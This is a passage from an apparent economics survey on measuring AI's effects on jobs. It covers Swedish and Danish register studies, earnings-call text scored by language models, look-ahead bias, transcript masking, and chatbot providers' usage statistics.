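Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that the decline in job advertisements follows monetary policy. With their own index of exposure to AI, advertisements for exposed jobs fell about 12% further than others after the rate rise, and the extra fall after ChatGPT's release was not significant. The result reverses with the score that the American studies use. The two measures put 85% of occupations in the same quartile of exposure, so classifying the other 15% differently is enough to change the result.

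The test has other weaknesses. The Riksbank kept raising its rate until September 2023, so $\beta_2$ includes the effect of the later rises as well as any effect of AI. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also moved differently before April 2022. The researchers calculated that a departure from parallel trends a quarter as large as the biggest one before April 2022 would be enough to overturn their result for the period after ChatGPT.

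To avoid the problem with the pre-2020 estimates, they also measured each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates from 2022 itself, as the change in its advertisements between January–March and May–November. The correlation between this measure and AI exposure was 0.04, effectively zero, which suggests that Swedish rate rises hit exposed and less exposed jobs alike. That seems at odds with the 12% extra fall in the table, which Lodefalk and colleagues attribute to the same rate rises. The starting points may explain the difference, because the 12% compares mid-2022 with an average that goes back to January 2020 and includes the pandemic, while the correlation uses changes since early 2022.

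#### Young workers in Swedish firms

To measure employment, the researchers used monthly tax records for every employee in Sweden up to June 2025. They compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same employer and month, which removes the effect of anything that hit the whole employer, including higher borrowing costs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed jobs relative to other jobs stayed within about one percentage point of its earlier level through 2023. It was 2.9% lower in the first half of 2024 and 5.5% lower in the first half of 2025. The fall reached 4.9% among workers aged 26 to 30, while relative employment rose 1.3% among workers over 50.

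The Swedish decline starts in 2024, which matches the within-firm results from the United States and is the best argument for taking both seriously. But a flaw in the Swedish estimate could produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect. The register that links workers to occupations stops in 2023, and Lodefalk and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the decline in the raw figures from 2024. The study classifies each worker by the most recent occupation on record. Someone who waited tables as a student and became an analyst in 2024 may still count as a waiter, and a graduate with no earlier job may not appear in any group. Either would reduce the recorded number of young people in exposed jobs from 2024 onwards.

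The 5.5% is also only roughly a percentage decline. About 70% of the cells for this age group contain no workers, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used the logarithm of employment plus one. If an employer goes from two young workers to one, this measure falls by 0.41, while an ordinary logarithm would fall by 0.69, so the true decline could be larger than 5.5%.

Differences before ChatGPT matter less for younger workers than for older ones. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the earlier trend was slightly upward, the opposite of the later fall. For workers over 50, extending the earlier trend gives a gain of 1.9%, so the 1.3% gain that the researchers found is not evidence of an effect of AI. They also ran a check with an imaginary start date of July 2022, but it adds little because it uses the same reference period as the main analysis and gives the same later figures.

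Finland has a similar economy but shows no such decline. Lodefalk and colleagues report that Kauhanen and Rouvinen applied the American within-firm method to Finnish records and found no displacement of young workers. If anything, employment in the more exposed groups rose slightly. The same method found a decline in the United States, so a weaker method can't explain the difference. Finnish firms may have adopted AI more slowly or have a different mix of industries, or the missing occupation codes may account for much of the Swedish decline.

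### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

All these studies measure what AI could do in an occupation, not whether workers there use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, March 2026), a revision of a widely cited paper, measures use directly. With Statistics Denmark, the researchers surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and office clerks. The late 2024 round drew replies from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked these replies to official records of pay, hours and jobs up to December 2024, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived.

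Two years after the release of ChatGPT, the estimated effects of adoption on earnings and hours centre on zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same holds for daily users, for people who reported large time savings, and in each of the 11 occupations.

Danish records, like American ones, show employment of young workers falling in exposed occupations. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young staff any more than other workplaces, and had not changed their hiring or layoffs. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the decline should have been steeper in the workplaces that encouraged their use.

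Work did change inside these firms. About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces with active initiatives had taken on new tasks created by AI, such as checking its output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of the job. Adopters were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' earnings. Too few people switched to affect the average, and workers whose careers were already advancing may be quicker to try new tools.

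#### How far the Danish result reaches

Finding no difference between adopters and non-adopters doesn't prove that AI had no effect. About 40% of workers in workplaces with no initiatives had used chatbots at work, and active initiatives almost doubled that share. The comparison is therefore between workplaces with some use and workplaces with more. If the effect on employment were proportional to the share of users, a difference of up to 2% between workplaces where 40% and 80% of workers use chatbots would be compatible with an effect of up to 5% between workplaces where no workers use them and where all do.

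Brynjolfsson and colleagues list further problems with comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Firms choose whether to adopt, and growing firms may be more likely to, which would hide job losses. A firm that has not yet adopted AI may still stop recruiting beginners because it expects to need fewer of them next year. An adopting firm may also take business from rivals, who then cut staff, and the comparison will show adopters doing well while total employment falls.

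The Danish data also end in December 2024, the year the American and Swedish within-firm declines first appeared, and before AI agents improved greatly in 2025 and 2026. The Danish study is the strongest evidence that chatbots did not cause the fall in hiring of young people in the first two years of generative AI, since it is the only one of these studies that observes who used them, but it is weak evidence about 2026. The American payroll data can't fill this gap, because ADP hides its clients' identities and nobody can match them to records of AI use. Young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Anthropic's Claude models most. But those states may differ in other ways, such as how much they depend on the technology industry.

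### From a gap between groups to a total

Even a gap that AI caused entirely would not give the number of jobs lost to AI. Let $s$ be the share of workers in exposed occupations, and let AI change employment by $g_E$ in those occupations and by $g_0$ in the rest. The total effect is

$$s\,g_E + (1-s)\,g_0 = g_0 + s\,(g_E - g_0)$$

Comparing occupations estimates only $g_E - g_0$. The month terms $m_t$ absorb anything that happens to both groups, so the method cannot estimate $g_0$, AI's effect on the less exposed occupations. To estimate AI's total effect, a researcher has to assume a value for $g_0$.

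The payroll figures show how much depends on that assumption. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations. By June 2026, employment had fallen 11% in these occupations and risen 10% in the others. The table gives two scenarios for employment without AI, both consistent with the resulting 19% gap.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Total | Jobs lost to AI |
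|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 57.0 | 43.0 | 100.0 | |
| June 2026, actual | 50.7 | 47.3 | 98.0 | |
| June 2026 without AI, if AI only removed exposed jobs | 62.7 | 47.3 | 110.0 | 12.0 |
| June 2026 without AI, if AI only moved workers to other jobs | 55.9 | 42.1 | 98.0 | 0 |

In the first version, the exposed occupations would have grown like the less exposed ones if not for AI, and AI reduced employment by 12 jobs for every 100 young workers. In the second, graduates who could not find office work took other jobs, and AI caused no net job loss. The true loss could be between 0 and 12, or outside that range. If unemployed graduates spend less in shops and restaurants, for example, AI also reduces jobs in the less exposed group, and the total loss could exceed 12.

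When data-centre projects create jobs for electricians and construction workers, who have little exposure to AI, the employment gap between the less and more exposed groups widens, even though AI has added to total employment. If the AI build-out also raises interest rates, jobs may disappear across all occupations. The comparison measures only the difference between groups, so it misses the part of the loss that they share.

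The payroll sample is also a problem because it includes only firms that were present throughout. Its total employment grew about 6%, while official payrolls grew about 3%. Young people whom these firms did not hire may have gone to newer or smaller businesses outside the sample. If so, part of the gap is a shift in hiring between employers.

Workers aged 22 to 25 hold about 7% of the jobs in the sample, so even a loss of 12 in every 100 of those jobs would equal only about 0.8% of the sample's total employment. Spread over 43 months, that is about 0.06 percentage points a quarter, far below the 0.23 points that a regression on sixteen quarters of national data could detect.

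## Using text scored by a language model after names and dates are removed

Comparing occupations gives little information about why employers changed their hiring. Managers often give reasons on earnings calls, the quarterly meetings where listed companies discuss their results with investors and analysts. A language model can score more than 100,000 transcripts, and a regression can use the average score for each quarter. But the model's training data may cover what happened after an old call. Many researchers therefore mask the text first by removing names, dates and other identifying details.

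### What the AI Economy Score measures

The AI Economy Score measures company managers' outlook for the American economy. Jha and colleagues used AI to produce it, but a high score does not mean that firms are using AI. The calls it is based on date from 2006 to 2023, and only the last four of the 72 quarters come after the release of ChatGPT.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could handle about 3,000 words at a time, so they split each transcript into parts of up to 2,500 words, typically three. For each part, they asked the model how the firm expected optimism about the US economy to change over the next quarter, and told it to use only the text supplied. The model chose one of five answers, which they scored from −1 (substantial decrease) to +1 (substantial increase) in steps of 0.5. They scored a part with no relevant information as 0, the same as "no change".

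A call's score is the average of its parts' scores. If the answers for a call's three parts are "increase", "no change" and "no information", the call scores 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. The national score is the average of all calls in the quarter. It has a mean of −0.013 and a standard deviation of 0.022, so it rises by one standard deviation if about four in every hundred parts change from "no change" to "increase".

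The model also gave a one-sentence reason for each answer. Among the reasons for greater optimism, 35% concerned the company's own finances, 32% consumer demand, and only 16% the wider economy. The score therefore largely reflects how well companies' own business is going, which may still be a good guide to the economy.

Jha and colleagues used the score in a regression to predict growth from the quarter before the call to the quarter after it. They controlled for the term spread, the real federal funds rate, a credit spread and growth in four past quarters.

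| Outcome | Extra growth per standard deviation of the score, no credit spread | The same, credit spread held fixed | R-squared with the three controls | R-squared after adding the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.38% | 0.75% | 0.454 | 0.493 |
| Industrial production | 2.93% | 1.1% | 0.520 | 0.547 |
| Employment | 1.41% | 1.2% | 0.288 | 0.365 |
| Wages | 0.24% | 0.27% | 0.790 | 0.857 |

Jha and colleagues highlight the larger figures, 2.93%, 1.41% and 0.24%, which come from regressions without the credit spread. Holding the credit spread fixed cuts the estimate for industrial production by more than half. The estimates for employment and wages change much less, although the employment estimate then just misses significance at the 5% level (t = 1.86). This pattern is plausible because managers know more about their own hiring and pay plans than bond investors do.

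The score also predicted better than the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists. When the GDP regression included both, the survey forecast added nothing. The comparison somewhat favours the score, because the survey closes around the middle of the quarter and the score includes calls from the whole quarter.

### How much rests on two recessions

For GDP, adding the score raises R-squared by 0.039. With 72 observations and nine coefficients, the F-statistic is about 4.8. Under the usual assumptions, a useless variable would produce a larger one roughly 3% of the time. Those assumptions are doubtful because the growth periods overlap and the sample contains only two recessions.

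Jha and colleagues mark eight of the 72 quarters as crises: the seven from late 2007 to mid-2009, and the first quarter of 2020. Suppose that in the 64 ordinary quarters the score has no relation to growth, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. In the eight crisis quarters, both are 3 points lower. The two series then have a correlation of

$$\frac{\frac{8}{72}\times\frac{64}{72}\times 3^2}{1+\frac{8}{72}\times\frac{64}{72}\times 3^2} = \frac{0.89}{1.89} = 0.47$$

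With 72 quarters, this correlation has a t-statistic of about 4.5. A researcher would report a strong predictor, even though it would be useless in an ordinary quarter. The credit spread also moves sharply in recessions, so controlling for it reduces this problem.

The real data show a hint of the same pattern. Jha and colleagues classified managers as pessimists if their outlook over the previous eight quarters had been low compared with actual GDP growth. In a regression on individual calls, the pessimists' scores had almost no relation to next-quarter GDP in ordinary times (a coefficient of −0.001) but a clear one in crises, when the coefficient was 0.085 higher. The researchers conclude that pessimistic managers forecast better in a crisis. The result also suggests that much of the score's predictive value comes from a few quarters.

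The score missed the start of the pandemic slump, which managers could hardly have foreseen, so the evidence that it gives early warning comes mainly from 2007–09. Rerunning the national regressions without each recession in turn would be a useful check, but Jha and colleagues do not report one. They find that the score predicts employment up to ten quarters ahead, but the longest forecasts need even more caution because 72 quarters contain only six separate periods of that length.

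### Look-ahead bias

Look-ahead bias arises when a model scores an old text after being trained on accounts of what happened next. GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so the model had probably been trained on many accounts of the 2008 financial crisis before it scored a call from October 2007. The AI Economy Score covers 72 quarters, and 63 of them fall within the period covered by GPT-3.5's training data.

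Even a small leak can make a score look much better than it is. Suppose that growth is $Y = 0.3S + \varepsilon$, where $S$ is an honest score with a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon$ is news that nobody could have foreseen, with a variance of 0.91. The honest score has an R-squared of 0.09. If a fifth of the future news leaks into the score, it becomes $S + 0.2\varepsilon$, and R-squared rises to

$$\frac{(0.3 + 0.2\times 0.91)^2}{1 + 0.2^2\times 0.91} = 0.22$$

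Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, showed that language models could recall exact economic and financial figures from before the end of their training data. Neither telling a model to respect a historical cut-off nor masking the text prevented this. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that once a model has seen the real figures, nobody can tell whether an accurate "forecast" comes from skill or memory.

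Forecasts of the real future are a better test. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation before the official figures existed and found them largely inaccurate and stale. When they asked ChatGPT to imagine itself in the past, its forecasts were about as good as standard benchmarks. Look-ahead bias would produce this gap between the two sets of forecasts.

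The size of the bias varies by task. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, asked GPT-3.5 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, then simulated buying shares on good news and betting against them on bad news. When they replaced the company's name with "Blahblahblah", average daily returns for 2015 to September 2021 rose from 0.25% to 0.31% with headlines collected from the web (p = 0.07) and from 0.11% to 0.14% with Thomson Reuters headlines (p = 0.02). Returns should have fallen if the model had been using its memory of share prices.

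Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a distraction effect, in which a model's general knowledge about a company interferes with how it interprets a headline. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, the model rated the news as bad for Allergan if the headline included the company's name and good if it did not. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. The bad rating may have reflected the later collapse, which was no help in predicting the next day's price.

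The same memory would improve a forecast two or three quarters ahead. A model is also much more likely to have memorized that a recession began in December 2007 than how one company's shares moved on a particular day, so look-ahead bias is a greater danger for a national economic score than it was for these headlines.

### How Jha and colleagues masked their transcripts

To test for look-ahead bias, Jha and colleagues masked a random 15% of their transcripts and scored them again. They adapted a method by Engelberg, Manela and colleagues and worked in four steps:

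1. Gemma-4B, a small language model, rewrote each transcript one paragraph at a time. It replaced names, industries, products, numbers and dates with placeholders such as "Company_1".
2. A search for fixed patterns removed any remaining years and months. A program called spaCy, which recognises names in text, removed people, organisations and products.
3. Another small model, GPT-5-nano, tried to identify the company, industry and year from the masked text. It named the right company for 34.7% of the calls, and the researchers dropped those calls.
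4. GPT-5-nano scored the remaining calls, which made up about 10% of the original sample.

The masked score raised R-squared for GDP from 0.454 to 0.491, almost as much as the original score did. Jha, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Generative AI for Economic Insights*, got 0.484 with an earlier masking method, apparently without testing whether a model could still recognise the companies. The similar results suggest that company names contribute little to the score's predictive value.

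This is weaker evidence about dates than about companies, and dates matter more in a forecast of GDP. A model that recognises a call as being from 2008 can infer that a recession was under way, whichever company is speaking. Jha and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to guess both the company and the year, but they report only its success with companies. They also dropped calls only when it recognised the company, so a call whose year was obvious could stay in the sample. For example, a retailer's remark that it had closed its shops because of the virus would date a call to 2020 without any names or numbers.

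Jha and colleagues say they chose the smallest OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, so that it would be less able to identify companies. That makes the test easier to pass, although the test is meant to find out what a capable model could recognise. The choice is partly defensible because GPT-5-nano also produced the masked scores, so it had the same knowledge when guessing and when scoring. But a model may fail to name a company and still be influenced by a vague memory of it.

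The remaining sample has about 200 calls a quarter. It probably contains fewer large, famous companies, since these are the easiest to recognise. Jha and colleagues report the masked test only for GDP, so it does not directly check the results for industrial production, employment or wages.

The size of the masked score's effect is also unclear. The masked score has a published standard deviation of 0.017 and a coefficient of 0.07. With those values, it could raise R-squared by only about 0.004, but the reported rise is 0.037. The standard deviation may come from the earlier masking method.

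Jha and colleagues also tested calls from 2022 to 2024, after GPT-3.5's training data ended. In these calls, managers' outlook for their own company predicted its sales and value added up to four quarters ahead. The test for sales one quarter ahead used nearly 20,000 observations. This is their best evidence that the method works when the model has not memorized the outcomes. They could not repeat the test for the national score because the period has only twelve quarters.

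### What masking removes and what it leaves

Masking can also remove information that an honest reader would use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. For a struggling retailer this is a sign of trouble, while for a profitable technology company it may be good cost control. After masking, both sentences become "FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees". Baozhong Yang, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to build the AI Economy Score.

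The researchers used 2,488 calls from after October 2023, when their model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. They asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each company was to have its credit rating cut within a year. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a chance of a downgrade 6.1 percentage points higher with the original text and 4.7 to 4.9 points higher with masked text. Leaving in either the numbers or the names of people and organisations raised the masked figure to 5.8. In most cases where the model cited the same passage before and after masking, the loss of context still affected its assessment, and it tended to rate the masked version as riskier.

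Wu and colleagues then compared calls from before and after the end of the training data. If the model had memorized downgrades, it should have done better on the earlier calls, but it did not. In this task, masking weakened the score without removing any bias they could detect. A weaker score after masking is therefore not enough to show that the difference was look-ahead bias.

Wu and colleagues also tested two masking methods. One used spaCy to replace names and numbers in a single pass. The other was the full method of Engelberg and colleagues, in which a language model masks the text and a separate run of a model tries to identify the company and date. If it succeeds, the first model paraphrases the text and the test runs again. The cycle repeats up to three times, with stricter instructions each time.

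*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives much stronger evidence that a language model can work out dates that have been removed. The researchers used gpt-6-luna to simulate how households respond to economic news. They left dates out of the economic indicators and newspaper headlines they gave it, but it still named the exact month in 81% of attempts. The only two months it missed by more than one month were August and September 2026, which came after its training data.

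*From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test of AI trading agents, used a stricter design and got a better result. It replaced share symbols with aliases that changed between trials, and dates with day numbers. Ten different attackers each tried to identify the share and the date, and they almost never recovered both.

| Study | What the researchers hid | Who guessed | How often the guess was right |
|---|---|---|---|
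| Wu and colleagues, single pass | Names, numbers and dates in calls | GPT-4o-mini | Company 66.9%, date 6.0% |
| Wu and colleagues, repeated cycle | The same, with paraphrasing | GPT-4o-mini | Company 9.0%, date 2.8% |
| Jha and colleagues | The same, plus industries and products | GPT-5-nano | Company 34.7%, year not reported |
| Lin and colleagues | Dates of indicators and headlines | gpt-6-luna | Exact month 81% |
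| *From Knowing to Doing* | Share symbols and dates in market data | Ten attackers | Both together, at most 1.5% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the texts and the guessers differ. They also depend on what counts as success. Wu and colleagues counted a date as identified only if the guess was within seven days. A model that placed a call in the right quarter would usually fail this test, even though the quarter is enough to link the call to a recession in its training data. The last figure counts only cases where the attacker found both items, so it doesn't show how often an attacker found the date alone.

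A model may recognise the period without using information about it. Lin and colleagues found no sign that their forecasts repeated the model's mistakes in recalling the consumer confidence index. Their method also beat a simple forecast by the most in months when the model recalled the index poorly. These tests are good evidence that the model did not recite remembered figures, but they don't rule out its use of more general knowledge. A model that recognises March 2020 can predict that confidence will collapse, even if it can't recall the number.

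### Alternatives to masking

The cleanest alternative is to score only text written after the model's training data ended. This leaves a very short sample, which starts again with each new model. A researcher who keeps an old model to avoid restarting the sample gives up the better reading ability of newer ones.

Another option is to train a separate model for each period, using only text written before it. In 2023 Glasserman and Lin thought repeated retraining would remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, but in 2025 Wu and colleagues cited two efforts to build such models. If their builders date the training text correctly, these models can't have learned what happened later, but they also have less text to learn from. If such a model predicts poorly, the text may have no predictive value or the model may interpret it badly. Comparisons between models are ambiguous in a similar way.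 With the term spread and real funds rate as controls, the regression for GDP had an R-squared of 0.448 when GPT-3.5 scored the calls and 0.207 when Llama 3, a much smaller model, did. GPT-3.5 may interpret the calls better, or it may have memorized more of what happened afterwards.

Researchers can also collect forecasts before the official figures come out, as Alam and colleagues did. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy* (2026) does the same for several US indicators. This eliminates look-ahead bias, but collecting four quarters of forecasts takes a year.

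Private text is a partial solution, because a model can't have memorised documents that nobody published. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (Gray, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) uses notes from about 22,000 confidential interviews that the Reserve Bank of Australia had held with firms and other organisations since 2001. Adding indicators from these notes to the bank's existing model improved estimates of current wage growth by about 20%. However, a model that tags the notes could still have learned from published sources what happened to Australian wages in a given year, and this could affect its tags.

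If none of these is possible, a researcher can still test for the bias. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) changes the date shown to a model to see whether its forecast changes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimates how well a model remembers each company and period, then checks whether its forecasts are better where its memory is stronger. For share returns, this second test attributed a non-trivial part of the model's apparent forecasting ability to memory.

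### Counting mentions of AI

Text can also measure AI activity itself. The simplest method is to track how often managers mention AI on earnings calls, for example by calculating the share of calls each quarter that contain "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "generative AI". The series is quick to update and begins long before ChatGPT. It measures how much managers talk about AI, much as Reyes's newspaper index measures press coverage.

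A single count combines statements with very different implications for output and jobs, as these invented examples show.

| Sentence on a call | What it records | Likely effect on the company's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| "AI data centres doubled our orders for cooling units." | The AI build-out | More |
| "Our AI assistant now answers half of all customer calls." | Use of AI at work | Fewer in call centres |
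| "We are selling more AI software to banks." | Sales of AI | More at the seller, unclear at the banks |
| "It is too early to say what AI means for us." | Talk | None yet |

If the first and second types rise together, the count could double while its correlation with employment stays near zero. A researcher should therefore count each type separately. A language model can sort the sentences, but someone should check a sample by hand to measure how often the model is wrong. Analysts' questions need their own category, because a manager who answers "no" to a question about AI still adds to the count.

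Managers also choose what to mention. When investors reward companies for AI plans, managers have a reason to talk about small trials. Mentions of AI may then rise after share prices do, with no change in how firms work.

#### Job advertisements that ask for AI skills

Job advertisements are closer to an actual decision, because an employer that asks for experience in machine learning usually intends to pay for it. The usual measure is the share of advertisements that mention at least one skill from a fixed list. This measure mainly captures firms that build or adapt AI, because a firm that buys a ready-made tool, such as a bank that buys a chatbot for its staff, may never advertise for an AI specialist.

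The share of advertisements that are for AI specialists, like the OECD.AI hiring index, can rise while employers want fewer AI specialists, if other advertisements fall faster. Researchers using advertisements normally have both counts and can check for this, so a study should publish both.

The word list also needs maintenance. "Agent" might mean a software agent or an estate agent. Some employers call themselves "AI-driven" in every advertisement, including those for cleaners, and others mention AI only to forbid applicants from using it. Adding new terms each year keeps the list current, but the additions themselves make the series rise. One remedy is to apply the newest list to the whole period and report the new series alongside the old one.

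#### What masking does to a sentence about AI

Masking can remove the words that show the adoption a researcher wants to measure. The next table shows an invented sentence from an insurer's call after each stage of the masking described above.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | In March 2024 Harlow Insurance gave Microsoft Copilot to 4,000 claims staff, and we will hire 15% fewer trainees. |
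| Company, date and numbers removed | In time_1 Company_1 gave Microsoft Copilot to number_a claims staff, and we will hire number_b fewer trainees. |
| Product name removed | In time_1 Company_1 gave product_1 to number_a claims staff, and we will hire number_b fewer trainees. |

In the last version, product_1 could be an AI assistant, a new telephone system or a company car. The text still describes a weak outlook for trainees, but removing the product name also removed the information that AI was adopted. Leaving the product name in, however, can identify the company. Glasserman and Lin point out that a headline about a new iPhone identifies Apple even without the company's name, so they removed up to twenty products and services for each company.

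Replacing "Microsoft Copilot" with "an AI assistant" would still record the adoption of generative AI. But the prompt that Jha and colleagues used also instructs the model to replace types of product, so the phrase would become "product_type_1". A researcher could relax that rule, but because office staff rarely had AI assistants before 2023, the model could then infer from the phrase roughly when the call took place. Any version of the sentence that records the adoption of generative AI also reveals that it comes from recent years.

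The practical solution is to work in two passes. The researcher first counts or labels mentions of AI in the original text. Fixed rules work here because they do not depend on a model's memory. The researcher then removes names and dates and has a language model score the manager's outlook. If a language model also does the labelling, the first pass needs care, because the model may label an announcement as mere talk if its training data showed that the company later abandoned the AI project.

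### Interest rates still affect masked text

Perfect masking would stop a model from using knowledge of the future, but it would not make the score independent of the business cycle. In early 2023 a manager might have been gloomy because loans had become expensive, and expensive loans then slowed hiring over the following year. The masked score would correctly predict weaker hiring, even though neither managers' gloom nor AI caused it.

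The same problem affects counts of AI mentions. When borrowing costs rise, managers have more reason to tell investors how they will save money, and AI is an obvious thing to mention. If a regression leaves out the interest rate, AI mentions will appear to predict job losses that expensive borrowing caused, even if every company name and date is hidden.

Jha and colleagues reduce this problem by controlling for interest rates and the credit spread. If the variables enter their vector autoregression in the order the paper lists them, the funds rate comes after the score, so the estimates assume that a rate change cannot affect managers' outlook until the next quarter. That is hard to believe for 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised rates several times and managers could discuss each rise within weeks.

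In a study of AI's effect on jobs, the AI Economy Score could serve as a control for the business cycle, but it can also be a mediator. One passage that the model gave the highest score mentions AI data centres among the large building projects that made the company optimistic. Another mentions customers' interest in generative AI. If the data-centre build-out raises both managers' optimism and employment, controlling for the score removes part of the build-out's effect from the estimate.

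Firm-level text helps with some of this because a researcher can compare companies in the same industry and quarter that do and do not describe using AI. These companies all face the same policy rate and national outlook. The comparison is still imperfect, because a company with heavy debts suffers more from a rate rise and may also be keener to announce savings from AI. Adding each company's debt to the regression would account for part of that difference.

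## Using anonymised records of what people ask AI

On earnings calls, managers choose what to tell investors about AI. Chatbot companies have more direct evidence in the conversations of people who use AI for work. They keep the text private, but several publish statistics drawn from it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has done this since early 2025 in its Anthropic Economic Index series. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have published similar studies.

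### From a conversation to a statistic

The index began with Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* They worked in four steps:

1. They sampled one million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans in December 2024 and January 2025, leaving out business customers.
2. Claude matched each conversation to the closest of nearly 20,000 tasks in O\*NET, the government database behind the exposure scores. The researchers arranged the tasks in a tree, so that Claude could move from broad groups to a single task.
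3. They dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, so that no published figure would describe one person.
4. They published each task's share of conversations, without any text.

Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37% of conversations but only about 4% of American jobs. About 36% of occupations showed some use of AI in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% in at least three-quarters.

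Those last two figures depend on the minimum count. A task that makes up 0.001% of conversations appears 10 times in a sample of one million, so the researchers drop it. In a sample of two million it appears 20 times, so they count it. A larger sample can therefore make AI seem to have spread to new tasks when nobody's habits have changed. Google's study of its Gemini chatbot has a similar threshold, and according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*, only 21% of tasks in the median occupation passed it.

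The timing of the sample matters too. Earlier releases of the index each used about a week of conversations. The March report, for example, covered 5 to 12 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). For the latest release, in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled every day and published monthly figures. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Comparing a week in February with a week in mid-April would therefore make a seasonal peak look like a sudden change in accountancy caused by AI. The monthly series avoids this problem, but it is still too short to test whether AI activity changes before employment does.

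### How the providers' studies differ

*Working with AI*, by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), studied 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), classified about 1.1 million messages. *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Chin and Richmond (2026), linked messages to users' stated jobs.

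| Study | What the model labels | A main result |
|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues (Claude) | The closest single task | 37% of conversations concern computing and mathematical jobs |
| Tomlinson and colleagues (Copilot) | Every matching activity out of 332 | Most use involves finding, writing or explaining information |
| Chatterji and colleagues (ChatGPT) | Topic, type of request and whether it is for work | 4.2% of messages concern programming |
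| Chin and Richmond (ChatGPT) | The main activity | 43.5% of job-specific messages concern another occupation's tasks |

Programming makes up a large share of Claude's records but a small share of ChatGPT's. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this partly to the two products having different users, and partly to Handa and colleagues counting only Claude conversations that might involve a job. A researcher who used Claude's records to measure all AI use would greatly overstate programming's share.

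The ChatGPT study also found that work messages fell from 47% of all messages in June 2024 to 27% a year later, while their number rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. The share alone would suggest that people were using AI less at work. The Anthropic index consists largely of shares, so, like the AI hiring index, it can fall while the activity it measures grows.

### Replacing a task or assisting with it

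The effect on jobs should depend on whether AI does a worker's task or helps the worker do it. Handa and colleagues sorted conversations with Claude into five patterns. Two count as automation, where Claude does the task. In a directive conversation the user hands over a whole task, and in a feedback loop the user mostly passes back results, such as the error messages from a program that won't run. The other three count as augmentation, where Claude helps the user refine a draft, learn about a subject or check their own work. In that first sample, 43% of conversations were automation and 57% were augmentation.

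Claude assigns the label based on the transcript. The researchers checked a sample by hand, but users have no input into the labels. Since its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) has also used Claude to assess how complex each task was and whether Claude completed it successfully.

Two users can both ask for a second draft and have their conversations classified differently. In the June 2026 report, a user who asks for an edited email and then wants it more casual is an example of a feedback loop, which counts as replacing. In the 2025 paper, a user who asks for a marketing strategy and then wants concrete metrics is an example of refining together, which counts as assisting. The transcript also can't show what happened next. Someone who delegates a report may rewrite half of it, as Handa and colleagues acknowledge, and someone who asks Claude to explain a tax rule may then decide not to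 hire an accountant.

The labels also depend on the model that assigns them. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 49% of the August 2025 conversations as replacing, while the older Sonnet 3.7 classified 45% of the same conversations that way. The rise still appeared in this check, but the four-point difference between the classifiers is equal to a large part of the change since the first report.

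The choice of product affects the share of replacing use even more. Replacing use made up 77% of traffic from businesses whose own software calls Claude, compared with about half in the chat application. In the June 2026 data, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat but only one prompt in Claude Code, which works more independently. The replacing share can therefore jump when workers switch products, even if they produce the same blog posts.

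Microsoft and OpenAI divide conversations differently. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft label the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If a café owner asks why a fridge is leaking, the goal is to repair equipment and the action is to explain a technical problem. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap at all. The researchers checked the model's labels against human ones, using a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the model and humans was about 0.40, and between two humans about 0.51, so even people often disagree about which activity a chat involves.

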